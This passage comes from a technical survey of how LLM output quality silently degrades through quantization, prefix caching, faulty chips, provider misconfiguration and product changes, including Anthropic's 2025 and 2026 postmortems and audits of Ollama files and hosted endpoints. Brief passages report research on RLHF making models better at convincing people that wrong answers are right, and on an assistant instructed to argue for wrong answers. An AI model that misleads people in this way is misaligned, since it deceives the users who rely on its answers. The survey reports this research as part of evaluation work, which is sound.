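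Such differences have more chances to arise during long reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the number and type of graphics processors and the batch size, while the models always chose the most likely token. With BF16 numbers, the standard deviation of AIME 2024 accuracy was 3.9 to 8.4 points for two distilled reasoning models, but 1.9 for two ordinary chat models. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points.

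More precise number formats reduce the variation in scores, but not always enough. FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but it has 10 significand bits where BF16 has 7. In FP16, the chat models' AIME scores did not vary, but the reasoning models' standard deviations were still 1.9 to 6.9 points. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines 59 prompts on which the same model gave different outputs in the two formats. In 34, the arithmetic of a single step was enough to change the token. The other 25 diverged only because of small differences that had built up in the KV cache.

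A comparison between a compressed model and its reference should therefore use the same hardware, software and batch size. Otherwise, differences in setup rather than compression may cause some of the flips.

### Prefix caching

An agent that calls tools sends the whole conversation back to the server at every step. With prefix caching, the server reuses the keys and values it has already computed for the repeated beginning. This should not affect the answer, but the rounding can differ because the server computed many of those values one token at a time, whereas a fresh calculation processes the tokens in large groups.

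*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often this changes what an agent does. The main experiment ran Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp on 80 tool-use conversations of about ten requests each, processing one request at a time and always choosing the most likely token. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. The table shows how many conversations changed when caching was turned on.

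| Weights | Changed, original run (%) | Changed, average over ten random orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_M) | 77.5 | 77.1 |

The figures from the ten random orders are more reliable, because what a server has cached depends on the requests it handled before. Each percentage comes from comparing a model with itself at the same precision, and a conversation counts as changed if even one token differs. In five tests of the 4-bit model with caching on and llama.cpp's default settings, 20.0 to 28.7% of conversations changed between one run and the next, so the 75.0% is not how often a 4-bit agent behaves differently when someone repeats a request. When Patodiya turned off a second cache that stores whole conversations, only one of 80 changed.

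The token probabilities support the account based on decision margins. In the 4-bit model, caching changed the token at 14 of the 33 positions where the top two logits were 0.03 to 0.1 apart, but at none of the 8,038 positions where they were more than 3 apart. Small margins were about equally common at 16 and 4 bits, but caching typically changed the margin by 0.16 at 4 bits and by only 0.028 at 16 bits.

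Most of this increase comes from how llama.cpp calculates with quantized weights, not from the rounded weights themselves. Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, so that llama.cpp used its 16-bit kernels on the same rounded values. The share of changed conversations fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5% in the same four orders. The kernels for quantized weights also round the activations to 8 bits, which may enlarge small differences, though Patodiya did not test this separately. The increase may also be specific to llama.cpp. In vLLM, caching changed 62.5% of conversations even at 16 bits, and Patodiya did not test quantized models there.

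### Changed answers and worse answers

The models solved too few of the tasks in these conversations to show whether caching makes answers worse, so Patodiya also used GSM8K, where accuracy was around 90%. Caching changed the text of 3.5% of answers at 16 bits and 41.5 to 48.0% in the quantized versions. But in 1,300 comparisons, only 20 answers changed between right and wrong. Caching corrected 13 and made 7 wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a similar result in vLLM, where caching changed the text on 34 to 47% of GSM8K prompts but had little effect on average accuracy.

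*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) also found that cached and uncached 16-bit calculations diverge. According to Patodiya, the paper reported a consistent shift in accuracy too, but Patodiya's experiment did not reproduce it. The two studies used different models and questions, so both results could be correct.

Differences in software can be harmful. Patodiya cites a study in which the choice of serving program alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Patodiya also cites a user's report that accuracy in vLLM fell from about 78% to 60% because of a prefix cache problem. A drop that large suggests a software fault rather than ordinary rounding.

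Even harmless variation makes errors harder to investigate, because a failure may disappear when someone repeats the request. Turning off llama.cpp's second cache made each request 5% slower on average, while recomputing every prompt took about three times as long. SGLang's optional deterministic mode also covers cached prefixes, but only with two of its three attention implementations.

### Faulty chips

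A defective chip can make a model's answers worse without changing its weights or software. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a faulty processor producing wrong results with no sign from the hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists manufacturing defects, aging circuits and aggressive voltage settings among the causes. Unlike quantization, such a fault affects only the requests that run on the defective machine.

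Much of the research concerns training, where a wrong value can affect every later update. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors into matrix multiplications. Some behaved like harmless noise, while others caused sudden jumps in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes similar experiments on models generating text and finds that the risk depends on the type of GPU instruction affected.

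Experiments that deliberately introduce errors show what a hardware fault could do, but not how often such faults spoil answers in real services, so they give little reason to suspect a defective chip when a hosted model gets worse. Software faults can also make a model worse, as a compiler fault did in a commercial service in 2025.

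## Human ratings and incident reports

People who compare a compressed model's answers with the original's sometimes notice a loss that barely shows up in benchmark scores. Readers miss many errors when they see only one answer. Users who complain that a hosted service has got worse may be correct but misidentify the cause.

### Side-by-side comparisons in several languages

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, asked native-level speakers to compare 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Command R+, a Cohere model with 103 billion weights. For each of 150 demanding prompts, a rater saw both answers in shuffled order and chose the better one. Two equally good versions would each win about half the time. The table shows how often the 4-bit version won and its average change on automatic benchmarks.

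| Language | Change on benchmarks (%) | Wins, human raters (%) | Wins, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Wins on easier prompts, human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3 | 41.7 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Spanish | −0.5 | 47.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Japanese | −1.7 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 51.3 |
| Korean | −0.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 46.0 |

Marchisio and colleagues report that Japanese performance dropped 16.0% in human ratings and 1.7% in automatic tests. The 16.0% is the relative distance from an even split, (42 − 50)/50. It measures how often raters preferred the original, not how much better they thought it was. If they had found the original very slightly better in every pair, the drop would have been 100%. The two percentages are therefore not evidence that benchmarks underestimated the damage ninefold.

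The Japanese figure is also uncertain. With 150 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about 4 points, so 42% is barely distinguishable from 50%. The 8-bit version's win rate ranged from 44% in Korean to 56% in Japanese, although its benchmark scores hardly changed. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the 4-bit version lost on the demanding prompts in all four languages and in English, where its win rate was 46.3%.

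GPT-4 gave almost the same Japanese result on the same answers, so the use of human raters does not explain the gap. The choice of task probably matters more. Without the math test, the average Japanese benchmark score fell by only 0.4%, which implies that the math score fell by about 8%. In the smaller Command R, which has 35 billion weights, 4-bit quantization lowered math scores outside English by 13.1% on average. Automatic tests detected substantial damage, but averaging the math scores with those from easier tasks hid much of it.

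Raters recorded their preferences without giving reasons, so they may have disliked awkward wording as much as faulty reasoning. A follow-up, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), found no disproportionate loss outside English on automatic tests of Llama-3.3-70B, but it had no human raters to judge how natural the text sounded. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), three raters found 4-bit versions of two small German models competitive with the others in a training exercise, though the test was small and the task undemanding.

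### Human labels on safety

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had four versions of Llama-3.1-8B answer the same 1,067 provocative questions. Five linguists labeled each of the 4,268 answers. Only two of the versions were quantized. The others were the original model and a 16-bit copy with its refusal directions deliberately removed.

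| Version | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Gibberish or repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4-bit (QUIK) | 90.8 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2-bit (QUIP#) | 78.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| 16-bit, refusals removed | 58.7 | 37.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The linguists found essentially no change at 4 bits, although individual answers could have flipped in both directions without changing the totals. The result covers only one 4-bit method, and a model judge found larger losses with two others. At 2 bits, the share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points. Unsafe answers account for 6.1 of those points and gibberish for 5.6, so nearly half the loss would have been obvious to anyone reading the output.

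The model judge's labels matched the linguists' on 92% of answers, but labeling every answer safe would have matched about 80%. The loss at 2 bits was 8.8 points by the judge's labels and 11.8 by the linguists', perhaps partly because the linguists had a separate category for gibberish.

Human labels can reveal either less or more damage than automatic ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, a keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, but the rise in harmful answers, estimated by calibrating on human labels, was 2.6 points. The two figures can differ because a reply that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help. The 2.6-point estimate is rough, since the two annotators labeled only 100 replies and often disagreed. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026)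 found the opposite error, as a model judge missed many replies that a person labeled harmful.

### Confident style and weak ability

An older experiment shows that side-by-side ratings can be badly misleading. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitations did no better on benchmarks of knowledge and coding than the same models before this training, and sometimes did worse.

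One prompt was a question about how actor-critic algorithms, a family of methods for training a program by reward, improve on REINFORCE, a simpler method. The imitation model's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that workers without expertise or much time can miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers', so using a model as judge did not solve the problem.

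An imitation model gains a style without the matching ability, while a compressed model may keep its style and lose some ability. The gap in ability between these imitations and ChatGPT was also far larger than a typical 4-bit loss, so raters could easily miss the smaller loss. Marchisio and colleagues' raters may have done better because both answers came from nearly the same model and differed little in style, which gave content more influence on the choice. Their prompts were also harder, and neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

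*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports, from 150 hours of human study, that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. Many of the chat models that people compress were trained this way.

### Finding errors in a single answer

Most users see one answer and have nothing to compare it with. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check reasoning in that situation. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario and a model's step-by-step moral judgment of it, and had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. In most cases, the researchers had inserted one.

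| Inserted error | Participants who reported an error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 |

Participants noticed most contradictions but missed about 60% of omissions. The 4-bit model that left out the 27th of February also made an omission, though a reader can recount dates more easily than check a moral argument. A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one, without changing how much participants trusted the model. Readers may notice fewer errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look for mistakes.

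Using a bad model does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an assistant instructed to argue for wrong answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the assistant persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant that was always right. This is a more extreme case than a compressed model, which is usually right. But the result suggests that a programmer whose code fails to run will notice a decline sooner than someone asking for advice that is hard to check.

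Models have similar trouble. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) describes a 16-bit model trained to recognize the output of its own 8-bit and 4-bit versions. It could not identify the precision from a single text. Given two texts, it did better than chance when one came from the 4-bit version, but it could not tell 8-bit output from 16-bit. Fluency also affects model judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), almost all the judges accepted fewer answers when unrelated facts interrupted the reasoning, which suggests that fluent reasoning had helped wrong answers pass.

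### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Users of commercial services have sometimes noticed a decline before the provider's tests detected it. In August and September 2025, three software faults, none involving quantization, degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model family. The company explained the faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

The first fault was a routing error. From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get many poor answers in a row while another got none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

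A second fault began on August 25, when engineers misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, was harder to find. Before choosing a token, the software narrows the list to the most likely candidates. To save time, it used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. The fault sometimes made this search return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so it could drop the most likely token. After "Paris is the capital", for example, the search could drop "of" even if its probability was 0.98, and the model would have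 to pick another token. Rounding the weights mostly changes the choice when the top tokens are about equally likely, but this fault could also change it when one token was far more likely than the rest.

Number precision did play a part. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom, and it happened to hide the faulty search too. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The problem came from inconsistent arithmetic and a faulty search during token selection, not from storing the model's weights with fewer bits. Anthropic later switched to an exact search and did more of the calculation in 32 bits.

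### Why the 2025 tests missed the faults

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The customer-service agents that kept their scores despite more failed tool calls show the same effect. A small share of misrouted requests also has little effect on an average. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points at the 16% peak.

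The company's privacy rules made the faults harder to investigate. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that engineers had limited access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The compiler fault could also disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company said the three faults together "created a confusing mix of reports" with no single apparent cause.

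User reports gave engineers a reason to keep looking and examples to work from. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate" the first faults it found. On September 9, it wrote in the log that two faults were resolved but that it was still looking into complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. The postmortem later confirmed that the TPU misconfiguration had affected Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28.

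### Three product changes in 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse for some users although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.
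- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once, when the user returned, but it repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on April 20.

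The tests failed differently in each case. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium effort, but the company judged the time saved worthwhile and made medium the default. It announced the change inside Claude Code, and most users kept the new setting. Many then said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company restored the old default because users preferred it.

The deletion fault got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions staff tested. Finding the cause took more than a week. Users had also complained that their usage allowance was running out too fast. Anthropic believes the same fault was responsible, because each deletion changed the stored conversation and the server could no longer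 reuse its cached work.

The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. It now plans to run broad tests on every change to these instructions and to have more staff use the same version of the program as the public.

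### What complaints can establish

In both years, users noticed real declines that standard tests had missed. But a user who sees forgetful or careless answers cannot tell whether the provider has quantized the model, sent the request to the wrong server or deleted earlier reasoning. In 2025, some users accused Anthropic of making Claude worse to save money, and the company replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders cannot verify this because nearly all the evidence about the causes comes from Anthropic. The statement also does not rule out deliberate product trade-offs, such as the lower reasoning effort in 2026, which left the models unchanged.

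These incidents became well documented because the company found faults. The two cases do not show how reliable user complaints are, because nobody has a comparable count of complaints made when nothing had changed. Anthropic says it initially struggled to distinguish the 2026 reports from normal variation in feedback. Sampling alone can give one user several poor answers in a row.

At the error-reporting rates in Park and colleagues' study, false alarms could outnumber correct reports. If 50 of 1,000 answers left out an important step, readers would flag about 20 of those 50 and about 147 of the 950 sound answers, so only 12% of the reports would be correct. Real complaints probably include fewer false alarms, since most people do not report every doubt, but the number of reports alone is weak evidence of whether a model has changed.

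A complaint is much more useful when it comes with a record of earlier performance, which can help to date a decline. According to a post on the personal site cozypet, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions during the 2026 incident and found that performance had fallen below her earlier baseline. Harder projects or a new way of working could produce a similar drop.

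## Surveys of published model files and paid services

A complaint about a worse answer is hard to judge without knowing how other copies of the same model perform. Several surveys provide that comparison by running the same tests on many published files or paid endpoints. Most of the files work, but a few low-precision ones can hardly complete a single task. Scores for hosted copies of one model can differ by more than 20 points, and the providers' declared precision explains little of the difference.

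### Broken files in the Ollama library

Ollama, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, is built on llama.cpp. Its official library offers models as GGUF files at several precisions. For *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya tested 305 of these files in August 2026. They came from 15 model families and included every chat-tuned file that could write code, had a stated precision and was no larger than 8 GB. All but 14 held quantized weights.

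Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short Python tasks, which typically took 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The tasks came from HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and 23 working versions of the Qwen2.5-Coder models had already solved all 15. Patodiya flagged a file if it solved at most two tasks while versions of the same model at 6 bits or more typically solved at least eight, then ran the flagged files on all 164 problems.

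Seven files were suspect. Six solved none of the 164 problems and the seventh solved six. All seven had nominal widths of 2 or 3 bits and at most 4 billion weights, and made up 15% of the files in that group. None of the other 257 files was suspect.

The broken files produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing. When Patodiya asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the 2-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote nonsense that began "program9 demon1 bil mess". One of the 3-bit versions wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but left out the line that returns the length.

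The count of seven is a minimum, because the rule requires a working version for comparison. All 12 files of deepseek-coder-1.3B, including the 16-bit one, solved between one and six of the 15 tasks. The 16-bit file solved 10% of the full set, while the model's developers report 65% on the original HumanEval under their own prompt. The cause is unknown. These files lack a setting that controls how the program splits text into tokens, but so do other files that work.

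The screen also detects only near-total failure. Patodiya retested 66 files that had passed, and each solved at least 17 of the 164 problems. But the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which had solved 13 of the 15 screening tasks, solved only 10 of 49 other problems, while a 4-bit version solved 28. A user who tried a few easy requests would probably miss that loss.

### Rebuilding the broken files

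To find the cause, Patodiya downloaded the developers' original weights for five of the seven files and quantized them again without calibration. For the four Qwen files, all 434 tensors (the tables of numbers that make up a model) were identical to those in the library. The Phi-3.5-mini file also matched when Patodiya used that file's older mixture of formats. The five files were therefore exactly what uncalibrated quantization produces, and had not been damaged during conversion or download.

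Patodiya then quantized the same weights with an importance matrix, llama.cpp's form of calibration. The table shows the best result among files made with such a matrix, including those from other distributors. It gives perplexity as a multiple of the 16-bit original's.

| File | Problems solved of 164, library file | Problems solved, best calibrated version | Perplexity, library file | Perplexity, calibrated |
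|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q2_K | 0 | 113 | 5,700× | 1.3× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_S | 0 | 30 | 80× | 19× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_M | 0 | 89 | 29× | 6× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_L | 0 | 86 | 32× | 6× |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | 0 | 37 | 27× | 1.5× |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 0 | Not rebuilt | Not measured | Not measured |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | 6 | Not rebuilt | Not measured | Not measured |

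Calibration restored the Qwen model's ability to solve problems at three of the four levels, though it still solved fewer than the 132 that its 4-bit library file solved. Only part of Phi's improvement came from calibration. A newer version of llama.cpp keeps some of the model's attention weights at 3 bits instead of 2, which by itself raised the score from 0 to 21. For the two Llama files, calibrated versions from another distributor also failed, so a different recipe might not have helped.

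The recipe alone does not determine whether a file will work. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still solved 13 to 15 of the screening tasks after the same uncalibrated rounding. More bits do not always help either, since the calibrated 2-bit version of the 3B model outperformed the calibrated 3-bit ones, for reasons Patodiya could not identify. llama.cpp will not produce its lowest-precision formats without an importance matrix, but it will produce Q2_K and the Q3_K formats without one.

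An earlier version of the study wrongly reported these files as defective conversions. It had compared them with another distributor's files, which were made with calibration, and the difference in recipe looked like damage. Downloading from a different source is not a reliable check either. The broken Phi file is byte-for-byte identical to two uploads under unrelated names on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and a third upload there contains the same tensors.

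### What perplexity and output statistics caught

Patodiya measured perplexity on five broken files, and it revealed the damage in all of them. The 4-bit files of the same models stayed within about 5% of the original models' perplexity. Since a routine measurement would have revealed these failures, they are not silent degradation in the strict sense. Users could still encounter them without warning, because the library's pages mentioned neither the recipe nor any test. The five files were still there, unchanged, in October 2026.

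Perplexity was a poorer guide to how well a model could still program. One calibrated 3-bit Qwen file had six times the original model's perplexity but solved 76 problems. A limit of 10 to 25 times the original's perplexity would separate the broken files from the 4-bit ones, but Patodiya chose that range after seeing the results and did not measure how many working files it would wrongly reject.

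Patodiya also looked for repeated phrases and answers that ran to the length limit. A rule combining these two signs flagged four of the seven broken files, along with six others, four of which were also nearly useless. It missed the other three broken files because their answers ended normally, including the one that produced a tidy function with no working code.

### Hosted Llama models in 2024

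Nobody outside a hosting company can rebuild the model behind an endpoint, so surveys of paid services have to rely on the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It used a statistical test to compare each endpoint's answers with answers from Meta's published weights and check whether both sets were likely to come from the same model with the same settings. It accepted a match with the weights run at either 32 or 16 bits.

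Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights: four at Perplexity (the AI search company), three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The test flagged none at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI or Anyscale. Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

Quantization is only one possible explanation. Two providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests. Together AI quantized models, yet all of its endpoints passed. Its quantization may have changed the text too little for the test to detect, or the company may not have quantized these models.

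The samples from Perplexity are, if anything, evidence against rounding. When asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, Meta's weights gave different publication details each time, while three continuations from Perplexity all named the same publisher and the year 1988. A low temperature would cause this repetition. Athmaram and colleagues found that rounding to few bits tends instead to spread a model's probabilities more widely.

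A different endpoint is also not necessarily worse. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could score the answers, the measured distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some of the largest distances were between versions that both failed almost every problem but gave different wrong answers.

The same test has since detected differences between official commercial models and those sold by unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions differently from the official models. A reseller could cause this by substituting a cheaper model, so such a result is even weaker evidence of quantization. Passing the test does not prove that a service provides the unaltered official model, since the test covers only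 the sampled prompts.

### Provider scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash

More recent surveys measure accuracy directly. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many hosting providers, regularly tests the providers' copies of popular models. Its *Auto Exacto* documentation describes two tests, each run on one named endpoint at a time with a fixed temperature. The first asks the GPQA Diamond science questions ten times. In the second, τ²-Bench Airline, the model acts as an airline's support agent and uses software tools to change bookings for a simulated customer. The published scores are averages over 32 days.

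Moustafa (*So you want to use OpenRouter?*, 2026) compared providers' scores for one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on September 7, 2026. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 90.2% on GPQA and 81.3% on the airline test. Most other providers scored close to that on GPQA but 5 to 7 points lower on the airline test. DigitalOcean scored 75.3% on GPQA and 58.4% on the airline test, and Nebius scored 75.6% and 65.3%.

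Moustafa also listed the precision that 27 of the providers declared. The medians in the table are calculated from the individual scores, and two of the 27 providers had no airline score.

| Declared precision | Providers | GPQA, median (%) | GPQA, range (%) | Airline, median (%) | Airline, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 5 | 87.9 | 70.8–89.1 | 74.1 | 71.7–75.4 |
| 8-bit | 11 | 89.0 | 70.5–90.0 | 75.4 | 70.8–76.6 |
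| 16-bit | 1 | 85.8 | – | 74.9 | – |
| Not declared | 10 | 87.6 | 75.3–90.2 | 75.0 | 58.4–81.3 |

The 4-bit providers typically scored about 1 point lower than the 8-bit ones, but with so few endpoints, chance could easily produce that gap. Providers within each group differed by far more than that. Moustafa concludes that precision is a bad proxy for quality and advises choosing providers by their scores.

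That conclusion is slightly too strong for this model. DeepSeek trained the V4 models with 4-bit expert weights, so a provider that declares 4 bits may be running the released weights unchanged. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effects of rounding a model whose developer did not prepare it for rounding.

On a second model, GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, the only provider that declared 4 bits scored 87.3% on GPQA, higher than 13 of the 14 that declared 8 bits. DigitalOcean, which was near the bottom for DeepSeek, scored 89.6% on GLM, so its DeepSeek result probably reflects how it had set up that model rather than a general policy of cutting quality.

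Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 15 points or more. Epoch AI, in *Why benchmarking is hard*, found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA under different prompts and temperatures, a range within the noise for 198 questions. OpenRouter fixes the temperature and repeats the questions, although it accepts runs with as few as 50 questions. On the airline test, the standard deviation between runs is about 1 to 4 points for most models.

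The airline test also has flaws, which OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page acknowledges. Some tasks require the agent to turn the customer down, and an agent that does nothing passes them. In another task, an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails because the scoring program looks for "23553". These flaws affect every provider, so they matter less when comparing copies of one model. Neither test includes harmful requests, so the scores don't show whether some endpoints refuse them less often than others.

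### Cost per solved problem for GLM 5.2

GLM 5.2 is a better test of rounding by providers, because Z.ai released it at 8 bits and others later reduced it to 4. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the newsletter writer collectgarbage compared Z.ai's endpoint with two 4-bit ones. Each endpoint attempted 30 hard mathematics problems three times, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. A runaway is an answer that reached the limit without giving a result.

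| Endpoint | Precision | Solved, of 90 | Runaways | Listed output price, against Z.ai | Cost per solved problem, against Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 8-bit | 88 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepInfra | 4-bit | 82 | 3 | 32% lower | 11% higher |
| Parasail | 4-bit | 85 | 2 | The same | 40% higher |

On these problems, the discounted endpoints ended up costing more than Z.ai's, mostly because of a few runaways. Parasail's two runaways accounted for 27% of spending on that endpoint, and without them its average cost per request was only 1% above Z.ai's. At DeepInfra, typical answers were about 6% longer than Z.ai's and fewer problems were solved. Those two differences would reduce the 32% discount to roughly 23%, so runaways probably account for most of the remaining difference there too.

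collectgarbage acknowledges that five runaways are too few to establish that 4-bit endpoints run away more often. The choice of problems also favored Z.ai's 8-bit endpoint, because the comparison used only problems it had already solved once. During selection, that endpoint ran away on 4 of 45 candidate problems, a higher rate than either 4-bit endpoint showed later.

Firmer evidence that the answers themselves had changed comes from Gao and colleagues' test, which found that both 4-bit GLM endpoints differed from Z.ai's. The test found no such difference between DeepSeek's own V4 Flash endpoint and two 4-bit ones, one of them also run by DeepInfra. DeepInfra's V4 Flash was listed at 36% below DeepSeek's price and cost 33% less per solved problem. These results would be expected if rounding a model after training does more harm than training it for low precision. But the comparison included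 only one model of each kind, so other differences between the models or their software could also explain the results.

The runaway answers contained fewer words such as "wait" and "but" than normal answers (0.40 per thousand tokens against 1.24 on Parasail). They were therefore different from the overthinking that the Meta researchers had described in small quantized models, and penalizing those words would probably not have stopped them.

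Published accuracy figures gave buyers little warning. Nvidia's page for its 4-bit version of GLM 5.2 shows it scoring higher than the original on three of five benchmarks, with a largest drop of 0.81 points. Yet according to collectgarbage, the provider Umans withdrew a 4-bit version after a trial of about four days, when users reported that its reasoning broke down in long conversations. Buyers who monitored reasoning length would also have been misled, because the third-party endpoints reported only 57 to 68% of the reasoning tokens they returned, although the total token counts used for billing were correct.

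### Templates, parsers and settings

Several faults unrelated to precision can look like damage from quantization. A chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and a model can fail badly with the wrong one. Two community files of deepseek-coder-6.7B, one 3-bit and one 4-bit, came without a template, so Ollama used a generic one. The models invented further turns of the conversation and solved 16 and 18 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. With the right template, the same files solved 98 and 101.

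On a hosted service, a parser turns the model's text into a structured tool call that other software can carry out. If the parser fails to recognize the call, the user sees the raw markup and the tool doesn't run. Moustafa, who runs an AI assistant through OpenRouter, saw this often and found that it was much more common with some providers than others. Willison had warned about this risk in 2025, because each model learns particular conventions for calling tools and a host can easily get them slightly wrong.

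OpenRouter tracks faults in tool calls by checking whether each call is valid, names an available tool and has arguments of the right form. These checks detect a broken parser, but they miss well-formed calls that the model should not have made. In one airline task, Llama-3.1-8B tried to change a booking for an invented passenger called John Doe. Such checks would have accepted the call because its arguments had the right form.

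Providers also handle the reasoning effort setting differently. Moustafa sent the same prompt to each DeepSeek V4 Flash provider at low, high and maximum effort, three times each. Most produced more reasoning at higher settings, but DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice did not appear to follow the setting. Ignoring it doesn't necessarily lower scores, since GMICloud reached 89.0% on GPQA, but two users who request the same effort may get different amounts of reasoning depending on the provider.

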